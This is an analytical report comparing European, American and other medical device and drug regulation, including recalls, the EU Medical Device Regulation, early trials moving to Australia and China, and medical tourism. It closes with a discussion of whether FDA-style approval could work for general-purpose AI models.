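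After adjustment for device type, regulatory route, company size and time, devices approved first in Europe had an estimated 2.9 times the risk of an alert or recall. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, partly because the American group had only 11 cases. The data fit a modest difference or a very large one, but are hard to reconcile with no difference.

Companies may have taken their most novel devices to Europe first. Some faults appear only after doctors have used a device on many patients, so a novel device tends to have more alerts than a familiar one, wherever it is sold. The devices that reached America first may have been safer because their designs were less novel or had had more time to mature. The adjustments deal with part of this problem, but no database records how novel a design is. The study therefore can't show how much of the extra risk came from weaker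 checks and how much from the kind of device that companies chose to launch in Europe. European patients bore the risk in either case, because European rules let these devices into ordinary hospitals at an early stage, when the FDA would have kept many of them in trials.

Industry figures had suggested that the two systems were about equally safe. An industry-funded analysis by Davis and colleagues, one of 20 studies of device regulation that Kramer and colleagues reviewed, estimated about 105 high-risk recalls in the EU from 2005 to 2009. Another group counted 113 in the United States over the same years. Because Europe approved more devices, similar totals would imply a lower European recall rate.

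But a recall happens only if someone notices a fault and acts on it, and Europe had poor means of noticing. It had no public database of device launches or recalls. When researchers asked the makers of devices recalled or withdrawn in Britain for their safety data, only 2% provided any. A low number of recalls could therefore mean that the devices were safe or that faults went unnoticed. Poor records are less of a problem for Hwang and colleagues' findings. Their European group included 103 devices that the FDA had never approved, and any unrecorded faults in those devices would make the true gap larger than the one they measured.

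Kramer and colleagues also describe five devices that the FDA rejected an average of 4.7 years after Europe approved them. The FDA's reasons for rejecting devices in this period included badly designed studies, missing data and results too weak to show a benefit. Recall counts leave out most failures of this kind, because a device that doesn't help patients may never break or injure anyone.

### What Europe gained from American trials

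Grennan and Town tried to weigh the drawbacks of waiting for better evidence against the benefits of having it, using coronary stents as their case. They gathered monthly stent prices and quantities from American and European hospitals for 2004 to 2013, and collected the published trials by hand.

European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans had it ten months earlier. But companies had published a trial for only 20% of the stents available solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved. Those trials averaged 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the American ones. Europe's wider choice made only a limited difference in practice, because the 81% of products that never reached America accounted for only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

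Many of the stents on sale in Europe were also going through American trials, so European doctors could follow the results. Grennan and Town compared these stents with others that were not in American trials. Doctors seem to have been about equally unsure of both groups at launch. Over time, their use of the stents in American trials became steadier and rose on average, as one would expect if they were learning that the stents worked. Their use of the other stents showed neither change. European doctors seem to have learned almost nothing from everyday practice, because nobody was systematically linking stents to patients' later outcomes.

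The FDA's rule applied to sales in America, but anyone could read the resulting research in journals. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had reduced its testing to the European level, Europeans would have lost 6.4% of the benefit they got from the stent market. Europeans received some of this benefit without paying for it. An American trial took about nine months longer because it had to recruit more patients, which cost roughly $14 million per stent at an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month. The manufacturer paid this cost, and American patients waited for the results while European patients already had the device.

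Here one country's strictness helped its neighbour, the reverse of Tiebout's elm disease, but the problem is similar. A government that considers only its own patients will require too little testing, because part of the benefit goes abroad. It may also be tempted to let another country do the testing. If every large market had followed Europe's example, European doctors would have had far fewer test results to read.

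Grennan and Town also calculated the best amount of testing. Europe could have gained 3% to 7% by requiring more, and the best policy in their model required trials at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Collecting better data after approval could, they argue, bring a further gain. In what they present as an extreme case, where doctors learned as much from everyday use as from a trial, at no extra cost, regulators could let products in sooner and the benefit would rise by 15% to 18%.

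These percentages come from a model of what doctors chose and what hospitals paid, not from counts of heart attacks or deaths. Grennan and Town treat the two systems' safety standards as the same and compare only their requirements for proof of effectiveness, so the comparison cannot show what weaker safety checks would do. Cardiologists follow new trials closely, but surgeons who work with less-studied products may learn less from research done for another country's regulator.

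### Did Washington respond by loosening its rules?

Manufacturers had reason to complain, because their riskiest products reached American patients much later than European ones. The average delay was about three years for 46 devices with full premarket approval, according to figures from 12 companies published by the California Healthcare Institute and the Boston Consulting Group. It grew from 1.2 years in 2004 to 3.9 years in 2010, although the first figure covers only five devices and the second only three. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 heart devices newly approved in Europe and found a delay of three to seven years. Only seven of the 27 had American approval.

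The delay was much shorter for ordinary products. Devices on the 510(k) route reached the American market about four months after Europe's, and by 2010 the average delay had fallen to 18 days. In a group of 105 such products for which the FDA wanted no new clinical data, the United States cleared 65 before Europe did. Europe's lighter rules gave it a large lead only in the small part of the market where the FDA was strict.

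Industry and its supporters used that lead as an argument in Washington. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) reports that speakers in a 2011 congressional debate disagreed over whether the European system was slick and efficient or opaque and patchy. Of the industry leaders surveyed in 2010, 75% rated their experience of the European system as excellent or very good, compared with 16% for the FDA. Kramer and colleagues thought the industry surveys were poorly done, but the surveys show what American politicians were hearing.

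After 2007, the average time to win premarket approval from the FDA rose by 75%, to 27 months, and clearance through 510(k) took 43% longer. If competition from Europe had been driving American policy, these times should have fallen.

Congress did change the law later, with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act altered how much evidence the FDA could demand before approval, put more weight on what regulators learn once a product is on sale, and set up a faster programme for breakthrough devices. These changes lowered some demands on manufacturers, and Europe's example probably helped the people who argued for them. But the act also relaxed parts of the law on medicines, where Europe was often the slower regulator. The wish to get treatments to patients sooner explains both sets of changes, so there is no need to assume that Congress was copying European device rules or competing with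 them.

The United States kept its requirement that the riskiest devices be effective, and the FDA still decided whether to approve them. It could do so because its rule applied to any device sold in the country. A Minnesota company could launch a heart valve in Germany first, and many did, but it still needed FDA approval to sell the valve at home. The United States lost early access to some devices but was in no danger of losing the market. It therefore had much less reason to relax its rule than Liberia's competitors had, since shipowners could change flags with paperwork.

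### Europe tightens its law

Europe moved towards America's stricter rules rather than the other way round. The European Commission set up a working group on problems with its device rules in 2002, and it published a draft of new ones in September 2012, a month before the fake hip became news. A year later the European Parliament's public health committee backed closer checks on high-risk devices before sale. The head of the trade group Eucomed called the plan a "PMA in disguise", referring to American premarket approval, according to Citeline's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry*.

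The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017. Mohn and Zehnder say the PIP fraud and injuries from metal hips triggered its main changes. As with thalidomide, harm to a jurisdiction's own people led to stricter rules.

The new law kept the notified bodies but made them all reapply for permission to certify devices, under closer supervision. It also required better clinical evidence from manufacturers. Under the old law, a company could often avoid a clinical study by pointing to a similar device. To do so now, it needs access to that device's technical file, which a competitor is unlikely to share. Independent expert panels give opinions on some of the riskiest products before certification. Notified bodies must also make unannounced visits. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* (Kyhlstedt, 2022) puts the minimum at one visit every five years for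 most devices and one every three years for the highest class.

The law also applied to products already on sale, which all needed new certificates. Closer scrutiny had cut the number of notified bodies under the old rules from 75 to 58 over several years, and few of them were ready when the new rules were due to start.

| Date | Notified bodies approved under the new law | Deadline then in force for devices with old certificates |
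|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 11 | May 2024 |
| January 2023 | 37 | May 2024 |
| December 2025 | 51 | End of 2027 for higher-risk devices, end of 2028 for others |
| October 2026 | About 53 | End of 2027 or 2028, as before |

In January 2023, according to Commission figures that Gandjour cites, 21,376 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. That was about 580 for each of 37 bodies, or some 34 a month, on top of any new products. The EU had already postponed the law's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it gave most old devices several more years because it feared hospitals would run short of devices. Those older devices could stay on sale with old certificates for more than ten years after the EU adopted the stricter law.

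### Manufacturers turn to America

Companies then began to change where they launched their products first. *Reforming medical device regulation in Europe* (Schönfelder, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 211 manufacturers, which found a shift away from the EU as the first market. Launches of innovative devices in the EU had fallen by 33% among large manufacturers and 19% among small ones. Among makers of diagnostic tests, they had fallen by 40% for large companies and 12% for small ones. The United States had become more popular, especially with large companies.

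Manufacturers have a reason to overstate the harm done by laws they dislike, but they had a similar reason in 2010, when they praised Europe and complained about the FDA. A bias towards lighter rules therefore can't easily explain why their preference switched from Europe to America. The switch is good evidence that rules affect where companies launch first, but weaker evidence that they affect where companies eventually sell, because a company that launches in America can still enter Europe later. For small manufacturers and products with few buyers, however, a European certificate may cost too much to justify entering Europe at all.

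Europe's stricter rules have not yet given doctors much more clinical evidence to read. Researchers in the CORE-MD project found public clinical evidence from before launch for 9% of the heart devices they examined and for none of the orthopaedic implants. Those figures do not isolate the effect of the new law, since many older devices remain on sale. More troubling, the new expert panels found serious flaws in clinical evaluations that notified bodies had accepted, such as samples that were too small and poor choices of study design. According to Schönfelder and colleagues, all of those products were still certified. The panels only advise, and the notified body, a firm that the manufacturer pays, makes the final decision.

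### Does the stricter law save lives?

Gandjour tried to estimate the new law's effect on deaths in Germany. Official reports attributed about 17 deaths a year to devices between 2005 and 2015, but hospitals and manufacturers fail to report many cases. Gandjour put the true number between 300 and 2,500 a year. He got the upper figure by scaling American reports to Germany's population. He assumed the law prevents 75% of these deaths, which would save between 225 and 1,875 lives a year.

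He weighs this against the harm to patients who lose a device because its maker withdraws it. He estimates that devices prevent 19,000 deaths a year in Germany compared with the technology of about two decades ago. In his central case, 15% of devices disappear. Doctors can replace many of them with something similar, but products for rare diseases and children are harder to replace. He estimates that these withdrawals cause 535 extra deaths a year, with a range from 163 to 1,589. Certification delays add a one-time loss of about 1,330 lives over the whole transition. He ran 1,000 simulations of the yearly figures, and the law did more harm than good in about 28% of them.

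The estimated benefit depends most on the assumption that the law prevents three-quarters of device deaths, which no data on the law's actual results support. The estimate of harm may be too low. If 15% of devices disappear and they are of average value, 2,850 deaths (15% of 19,000) are at stake before doctors find any substitutes. Gandjour's formula divides these deaths between rare-use and ordinary products, but its weights add up to only 58%, so it omits the rest. Including them in proportion would raise the central estimate from 535 deaths to about 920. Companies probably keep their most valuable devices, which would justify some reduction, but the formula does not derive its weights from that. The chance of net harm may therefore be higher than 28%.

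The model also leaves out outcomes other than death, such as the pain of a failed hip and a second operation to replace it. It is mainly useful for showing that both effects could be large. A strict law can protect patients from bad products, but it can also harm them by keeping useful ones off the market, as Peltzman argued about American drugs in 1973.

### The proposal to simplify

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that the law has improved the safety and performance of devices, but at high and often disproportionate costs. It gives two reasons for change. Companies are withdrawing or delaying products that patients need, and burdensome rules may make the European market less competitive with others. The first reason would apply even if no other country made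 devices. The second is the reasoning behind a race to the bottom, stated openly by a government that had chosen the stricter rules eight years earlier.

The proposal would relax several requirements on manufacturers. Certificates would no longer expire at fixed intervals, notified bodies would audit factories less often, and some types of device would need less involvement from a notified body or none. Manufacturers could rely on more kinds of evidence. Breakthrough devices and those for rare conditions would have a special route. The proposal would also limit how far the AI Act applies to devices that contain AI.

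The revision would also tighten supervision of the notified bodies. Experts from the Commission and other member states would join national officials in monitoring them, so a government could no longer oversee a lenient body alone. The EMA would help national authorities coordinate. These changes address the weakness that the fake hip exposed, so the revision would not simply restore the old system. Its effect on safety will depend on whether better supervision of these bodies makes up for fewer checks on the products.

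A more radical change would give the decision to a public agency, as in the United States. Manufacturers, doctors, hospitals, national regulators and the notified bodies have all called for some kind of centralized European structure, but Schönfelder and colleagues found that each group's proposal left certification with the notified bodies. The doctors' group left it there because it considered the alternatives politically impossible.

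MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, supports the revision but wants specific changes. National governments also broadly welcome it. Several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications, and the governments had not yet agreed on a common position by the time of a June progress report (Council of the European Union, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, 2026). The Parliament's public health committee has since approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026) and must then settle a final version with the governments. Schönfelder and colleagues expect the changes to take effect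 in 2027.

One open dispute is over certification fees. The Commission wants small manufacturers to pay less, and several governments fear that this would threaten the finances of the notified bodies, some of which are small firms themselves.

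## Where have lax medical regimes drawn business from strict ones?

In some parts of medicine, a country with lighter rules can attract work or customers from a stricter one. A company can test a new drug on people in another country, patients can travel for treatment, and a factory can supply a market from another continent. But a company can't avoid FDA approval by moving its laboratory abroad.

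### Early trials in Australia

Before a company gives a new drug to people in the United States, it must send the FDA its animal studies, manufacturing data and trial plan, then wait up to 30 days for an objection. In Australia, a company usually just notifies the national regulator, and an ethics committee judges both the science and the ethics of the trial. Australia also has a route that requires the regulator's approval, but the regulator approved only two trials that way in a year, according to Policinska and Cecchele (2026) in *Clinical Trials and Good Clinical Practice*.

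Companies started 18 early cancer trials in Australia in 2012 and 75 in 2022, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026), the report of a meeting funded by the American biotech industry's trade association. North American firms sponsored 42% of these trials, according to IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), which recommends that the United States copy parts of the Australian system. Asian firms' share rose from 6% to 39% over the decade, so Australia was drawing business from Asia as well as North America.

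IFP estimates that an early trial costs about 28% less in Australia than in the United States, and the Australian government refunds 43.5% of eligible spending to small firms without revenue. A trial that costs $3 million in the United States would cost about $2.2 million in Australia, or $1.2 million after the refund. The time saved matters more. In IFP's typical timeline, a company takes 26.5 months from choosing a drug to giving the first dose in the United States, and 19 months in Australia. A small biotech firm spends roughly $2 million a month, so the extra seven and a half months use up about $15 million. These timings come largely from interviews with people in the industry, who want faster trials.

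The FDA's 30-day review explains little of the gap in speed between America and Australia. Companies spend most of the extra time preparing manufacturing data, some of which the FDA doesn't formally require, and then waiting for ethics boards and hospital contracts. Both countries apply ICH's guideline on good clinical practice. IFP says Australia exempts early trials from good manufacturing practice, but Policinska and Cecchele, who work for the Australian regulator, say the exemption covers only the manufacturing licence. Australia's system is clearly quicker than America's, but its safety standards may not be lower.

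IFP reports no evidence of worse safety in more than 18,000 Australian trials since 2006. Many of those were later-stage trials, so the total is weak evidence about the riskiest first doses. In 2025 Australian inspectors visited 21 trial sites and found 17 major deficiencies but no critical ones. This is reassuring but also weak evidence, because even if one site in ten had a critical deficiency, inspectors who picked 21 sites at random would have an 11% chance of finding none.

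Strict approval has not prevented disasters either. *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*, Hwang's (2026) written testimony to Congress, describes a 2006 trial in London in which six healthy volunteers had a catastrophic immune reaction, and a 2016 trial in Rennes that left one participant brain dead. Hwang uses these cases to argue for keeping the FDA's oversight. They show how dangerous a drug's first trial in humans can be, but the British and French regulators had authorised them.

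### China's growing share

In 2021 China passed the United States in share of the world's Phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly test safety. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that these trials take nine months in China and up to two years in the United States, and that America risks "being left behind".

China appears to have added trials more than it has taken them from other countries. Hwang reports that the combined US and EU share of early cancer trials across the US, the EU and China fell from nearly 90% in 2015 to about 50% in 2023, while the number of US and EU trials stayed fairly stable. If the US and the EU had 90 of 100 trials and China then added 80 new ones, the combined US and EU share would fall to 50% without any trial moving. Reagan-Udall's figures also support this view, since Chinese companies started 77% of the trials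 in China in 2025 and American companies started 11%.

Some early trial work has moved out of the United States, though. Hwang's preliminary analysis of cancer drugs approved by the FDA found that the share of first-in-human trials with an American site fell from 98% in 2018–2021 to 88% in 2022–2025.

China is fast partly because its regulator grew from 200 reviewers in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024. But *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's roadmap, notes that China also lets researchers start some cell and gene therapy trials under more flexible rules, with some loss of oversight and quality control. Evidence on the quality of Chinese research is mixed. According to one review cited by Hwang, about one in eight randomised cancer trials authorised in China gave the comparison group worse treatment than local guidelines recommended. But among new cancer drugs approved by regulators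 in the United States, the EU or Japan, 37% of those from China offered substantial benefit, compared with 16% of the rest. That comparison leaves out Chinese drugs that none of those regulators approved.

### Washington's response

The United States can still decide which evidence it accepts when a company applies to sell a drug. In 2022 and 2025 the FDA's advisers voted against two cancer drugs, partly because one drug's main trial took place entirely in China and the other's had too few American patients. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas* reports that senior FDA officials have since promised "greater scrutiny" of foreign data. Some members of Congress want to stop the FDA from considering certain Chinese data at all, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026).

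The government has also tried to speed up American trials. Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* that the government announced Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026 and that the FDA launched the plan's main pilot scheme on 15 September. In the pilot, research institutions help a company prepare its application and send the FDA their recommendations on each part as it is finished. The FDA can still stop the trial. IFP, which likes the Australian model, worries that the pilot will only add another layer of review. Hwang worries instead that an institution might go easy on a few companies if they provide most of its review income. Europe's notified bodies had a similar conflict of interest.

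The FDA first proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that held their first human trials overseas. After talks with the industry, it switched to a discount of about $2 million for companies that held them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration puts "America First" twist on drug reviews* (2026) describes the discount as a 50% cut in the application fee and reports that Congress must consider the proposal before the current fees expire in September 2027.

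The discount probably won't bring many trials back. A company receives it only when it applies to sell the drug, on average nine years after the first human trial, and about nine in ten drugs fail along the way. At those odds, the discount is worth about $200,000 to a company choosing where to begin, far less than the company gains from starting months earlier in Australia.

The American response is the clearest case in medicine of a strict country easing its demands because work was going to other countries. The easing has been mild so far, since the FDA is mainly telling companies to stop sending data it never required.

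### Patients who travel

When patients travel for treatment, the strict country has less control because the clinic doesn't need to sell anything there. For years, clinics in Mexico, Panama and elsewhere have sold stem-cell injections that American and European regulators have not approved. No authority counts the customers, and most known injuries were reported by doctors who treated patients after they returned. Jim Gass, an American recovering from a stroke, had injections in China, Argentina and Mexico, and doctors in Boston later found a mass of another person's cells growing in his spine. Gene therapy clinics attract similar customers. In *Six Patients with Dementia Went to Mexico for an Unproven Gene Therapy*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Bioethics, bioethicist Leigh Turner discusses one company's claim to have treated six Americans with dementia.

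Próspera, a semi-autonomous city on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies choose which law they operate under. Its published health rules allow a business to follow British or Swiss rules, for example, or rules written for the city. Patients must give informed consent. Minicircle, an American gene therapy company, opened a clinical site there in 2021, and Unlimited Bio, which works on ageing, incorporated there in 2024 (Fattorini, 2025, *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging*).

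The two small companies represent only a small movement of business. Unlimited's chief executive told Pharmaceutical Technology that most of its patients come from outside Honduras, and others interviewed doubted that the FDA would accept data gathered in Próspera. A company that hopes to sell in America therefore gains little by testing there, but one that only wants to treat visitors doesn't need the FDA, just as the owner of a ship on its last voyage doesn't need European ports.

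### Montana and Florida

In 2025 two American states, including Montana, allowed the same kind of business at home. Federal law already let some seriously ill patients who had run out of approved options try unapproved drugs that had passed a Phase 1 trial. Montana removed the medical eligibility requirements in 2023, and in May 2025 it passed a law to license clinics that offer such treatments, according to Duane Morris (2025). A healthy person who wants to live longer can now qualify. Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* reports that supporters hoped the state would become a centre for medical tourism.

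Montana proposed 25 detailed rules for the clinics only in April 2026, so it is too early to count patients or injuries. The state health department's final rules (Montana DPHHS, 2026) include a definition that covers institutions that have gathered evidence equivalent to a Phase 1 trial under another regulator. This may allow treatments tested abroad into Montana.

Florida's law, in force since July 2025, is narrower. Under *CS/CS/SB 1768* (Florida Senate, 2025), doctors may give unapproved stem-cell therapies for orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain, using cells from facilities that meet set standards. *New Florida stem cell law risks far more consumer harm* (2025), a post on the stem-cell blog The Niche, argues that there is no reason to legalise unproven injections. In 2015, three women lost much of their sight after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into their eyes.

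Neither state can repeal federal drug law. A doctor who follows Florida's rules may still be breaking the FDA's, so the effect of both state laws depends heavily on whether the federal government enforces federal drug law.

### Japan's early approvals

In 2014 Japan relaxed its conditions for selling regenerative products, such as cell and gene therapies. A company can now sell a product for a limited time once it has confirmed that the product is safe and can predict that it will work. The company must then collect evidence that it does work, and national health insurance pays for the product in the meantime.

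Terumo's HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells for severe heart failure, won this kind of approval in 2015 after a trial in seven patients. It left the market in 2024 and had not been shown to work, according to Citeline's *HeartSheet's Challenges And Withdrawal Hurt Japan's Cell Therapy Hopes*. The approval for Collategene, a gene therapy, expired that same summer, according to *Regulatory Updates on Regenerative Medical Products in Japan* by PMDA, the country's drug regulator. Stemirac, for spinal cord injuries, was the first product to come close to full approval. Pharma Japan reports that an expert panel backed it in October 2026, twelve years after the scheme began.

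*Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025) warns that the scheme may endorse costly treatments of unclear value at public expense. Japan has since tightened pricing for conditionally approved products but has kept its low standard of evidence. In 2026 it approved Amchepry, a cell therapy for Parkinson's disease, after another trial in seven patients, according to The Medicine Maker.

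Other governments only partly followed Japan. Taiwan passed a law in 2024 that allows conditional approvals lasting up to five years. In the United States, a 2016 bill would have created something similar, but Congress chose a faster review that still requires evidence of efficacy. Japan also did not draw much business away from stricter countries. Japanese companies brought HeartSheet, Collategene and Stemirac to market, and a Japanese approval would not have let a foreign company sell in America or Europe.

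### Heparin and cough syrup

Drug manufacturing moved to China and India mainly because it was cheaper there, and only partly because oversight of factories was weak. But the move left strict countries dependent on factories they rarely inspected. In early 2008, American patients began to have severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had mixed in a cheap chemical that standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths possibly linked to the contaminated drug, which regulators found in 11 countries.

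The FDA had approved the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient without an inspection, because staff had confused it with another plant with a similar name. China's drug regulator had not inspected it either, because the owners had registered it as a chemical producer. The American purity standard had applied to this heparin, but nobody had checked whether the plant could meet it.

The FDA responded by blocking the plant's products, requiring tests that could detect the chemical, and opening offices in China. A 2012 law made generic drug companies pay fees that fund more foreign inspections and let the FDA refuse drugs from any factory that blocks its inspectors. These powers restore the importing country's standard by tying market access to factory inspections. Border testing alone is less reliable because a test detects only the substances it was designed to find.

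Poorer countries often cannot test the medicines they import. The Gambia had no laboratory that could do so in 2022, when about 70 children there died of kidney injury after taking Indian cough syrups. The WHO said the syrups contained toxic industrial solvents, but India's government disputed that they caused the deaths. Dozens of children in Uzbekistan also died after taking syrup from another Indian company.

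In 2023 India began to require government-approved laboratory tests of cough syrups before export, and The Gambia required its own pre-shipment tests of Indian medicines. The strict regime's response to contaminated heparin had depended on money and inspectors that The Gambia lacked, so The Gambia had to make exporters pay for the testing. India's new rule did not cover syrup sold within India, where a contaminated syrup killed more than 20 children in 2025.

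### The case for lighter rules

Defenders of lighter regimes argue that caution also harms patients, as Peltzman did about the drug lag. IFP points out that an early human trial lets a company drop a bad drug sooner and spend the money on a better one. It also expects more treatments designed for one patient, which can never go through a large trial and may not be affordable under manufacturing rules written for mass production. Fight Aging!'s *Bringing Affordable VEGF Gene Therapy to Medical Tourism Clinics* goes further, claiming that companies can treat medical tourists with cheaper batches that should be about as safe.

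The argument is strongest where the lighter regime produces evidence that others can use. Australian trials do, because companies run them under international standards and take the results to the FDA. Doctors learn very little from a clinic that charges each visitor and has no comparison group, even if some of its patients improve. Japan's scheme produced evidence, but slowly. HeartSheet was on sale for nine years before it was removed, and patients and insurers paid for it meanwhile.

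### Is undercutting mainly about where the work is done?

| Case | What moved | What the laxer rule was tied to | What the strict country still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and China | Some early trials | The place of the trial | Whether to accept the data |
| Clinics abroad, including Próspera | Patients | The place of treatment | Almost nothing |
| Montana and Florida | Patients, if supporters are right | The place of treatment | Federal drug law |
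| Japan | Few foreign firms | The place of sale | Its own approvals |
| Heparin and cough syrup | Production | The place of the factory | Entry to its market, if it can inspect or test |

Most of these cases fit the theory that regulatory competition affects rules that apply where the work is done. Japan is the main exception. It relaxed a rule that applies where products are sold in order to help its industry and patients, and the change gave foreign firms little reason to move there.

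Treatment abroad fits the pattern less well, because the clinic provides and sells treatment in the same place and patients travel to it. Like Tiebout's families, these patients live with the rules they choose, but a family can visit a school before moving, while someone with dementia can hardly judge a gene therapy. Heparin is an exception for a different reason, because the American place-of-sale rule was strict but enforcement failed.

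## How far do the medical lessons carry over to AI?

A drug regulator approves one substance for a particular disease and dose. It judges the drug by trial results that other regulators can also read, and if it refuses approval, nobody may sell the drug in that country. A bad drug mostly injures patients in the country that approved it, and hospitals and insurers usually want evidence before they pay. These conditions helped regulators agree on common trial standards, and helped the United States keep strict device rules while Europe had lighter ones. General-purpose AI models meet some of these conditions poorly.

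### A drug and a general-purpose model compared

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a chatbot can change within months. Its developer may retrain it, rewrite the instructions it runs on or connect it to new tools. Other companies may build the underlying model into products for banks, schools and hospitals. A regulator that approved the model in March would have examined only part of what people use in June.

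Drug regulators also broadly agree on what to measure. They compare deaths, strokes or side effects in treated and untreated patients, and weigh benefit against harm for one disease. A general-purpose AI model has many uses, so regulators have no single benefit to weigh against its harms.

Models are easier to test in one respect, though, because a tester can question them millions of times without hurting anyone. If a model gives no dangerous answers in about three million attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that it gives them less than once in a million attempts. No drug trial has nearly that many patients. But the calculation assumes that the test questions resemble those people will ask, and someone planning a cyberattack will search for the rare question that gets a dangerous answer.

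Even a good test needs an agreed line between safe and dangerous. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, AI has no equivalent of the hazard categories that determine which safeguards a nuclear facility needs. The proposal would give federal agencies six months to publish similar categories for AI. That looks optimistic, since ICH took 19 months to finalize a draft guideline on drug storage.

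An authority's power to refuse a sale depends more on the law than on the product. Neither European nor federal American officials can currently block a model's release. Legislatures could give them that power, but a refusal would be harder to enforce than with pills because people can use a model remotely or download it.

The greatest difference is probably who gets hurt. Bad advice from a chatbot mainly harms the user, much as a drug's side effects harm the patient. But when someone uses a model to attack a hospital network or make a pathogen, the victims may live anywhere. A country that hosts a careless developer then bears only part of the harm, which gives it a reason to keep its rules lax. After thalidomide and the PIP implants, lawmakers could protect their own citizens by tightening the rules for products sold at home. A similar AI law would not stop an attacker from using a model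 bought in another country.

Buyers also put less pressure on AI developers to prove that their products are safe. A company that buys a model has good reason to test whether it does the job, but little reason to check whether strangers could misuse it. Even expert buyers may struggle to judge AI. American healthcare providers have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Providers have an interest in avoiding liability, but if they are right, demand from hospitals can't replace a regulator's checks.

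### Should AI have its own FDA?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, wants an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. In December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a proposed American law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys dangerous systems, and would ban the worst ones. The main argument for requiring approval is that some harms would be too large or too hard to reverse for a later fine to help much.

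The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and obtain a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They give four reasons why a simple version of it would suit the most advanced AI badly. Officials would have trouble defining the product. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms. The risks may spread beyond the people who use the product. And many firms take part in building, adapting and deploying a model.

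Medicine has had versions of all four problems. Many firms contributed to the contaminated heparin, for example, but American law could still hold the importer to one standard. Uncertainty about harms is more difficult, because an experiment can miss an effect nobody thought to look for. But Frances Kelsey did not have to predict thalidomide's birth defects to keep the drug off the American market. An AI regulator with the same power could refuse a model because the evidence of its safety was too weak, even if it couldn't identify a specific danger. It might also delay many harmless and useful models, as critics said the FDA did with drugs.

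Carpenter and Ezell leave approval open as an option, but suggest that governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, goes further and proposes approval for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission to begin a large training run and again to deploy the finished model. The deployment requirement could be a place-of-sale rule, which would bind foreign developers too. Unless governments also made the training requirement a condition of sale, it would be a place-of-work rule, and a developer might avoid it by training abroad, as biotech firms do when they take early trials to Australia.

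A rival American plan would give much of the work to an industry body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes how companies and the administration could agree on a regulator like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The makers of the fake hip could look for a lenient assessor among many notified bodies. AI developers could not do that with a single regulator, but they might still influence the rules if they funded it and helped to run it.

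Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally sceptical of new AI regulation and would rather apply each industry's existing laws. He sees some practical merit in making developers evaluate internal models before using them to build the next ones, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. Medical devices are a good test of his approach because regulators already apply medical device law to AI.

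### How the United States authorises AI devices

The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995. By September 2026 its public list contained 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them for radiology, according to Mesko in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The list is not comprehensive, because the FDA finds devices partly by looking for AI terms in public summaries.

| Route to the American market | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices by September 2026 |
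|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | 1,553 |
| De Novo | A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device is acceptably safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Clinical evidence shows that a high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 |

The FDA can refuse all these products, but it applied its strictest test to only 1.3% of them. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites a review of 691 devices in which fewer than 2% reported a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. Manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of them. The FDA may have seen evidence that the public documents left out, but doctors can't use unpublished evidence to choose between products.

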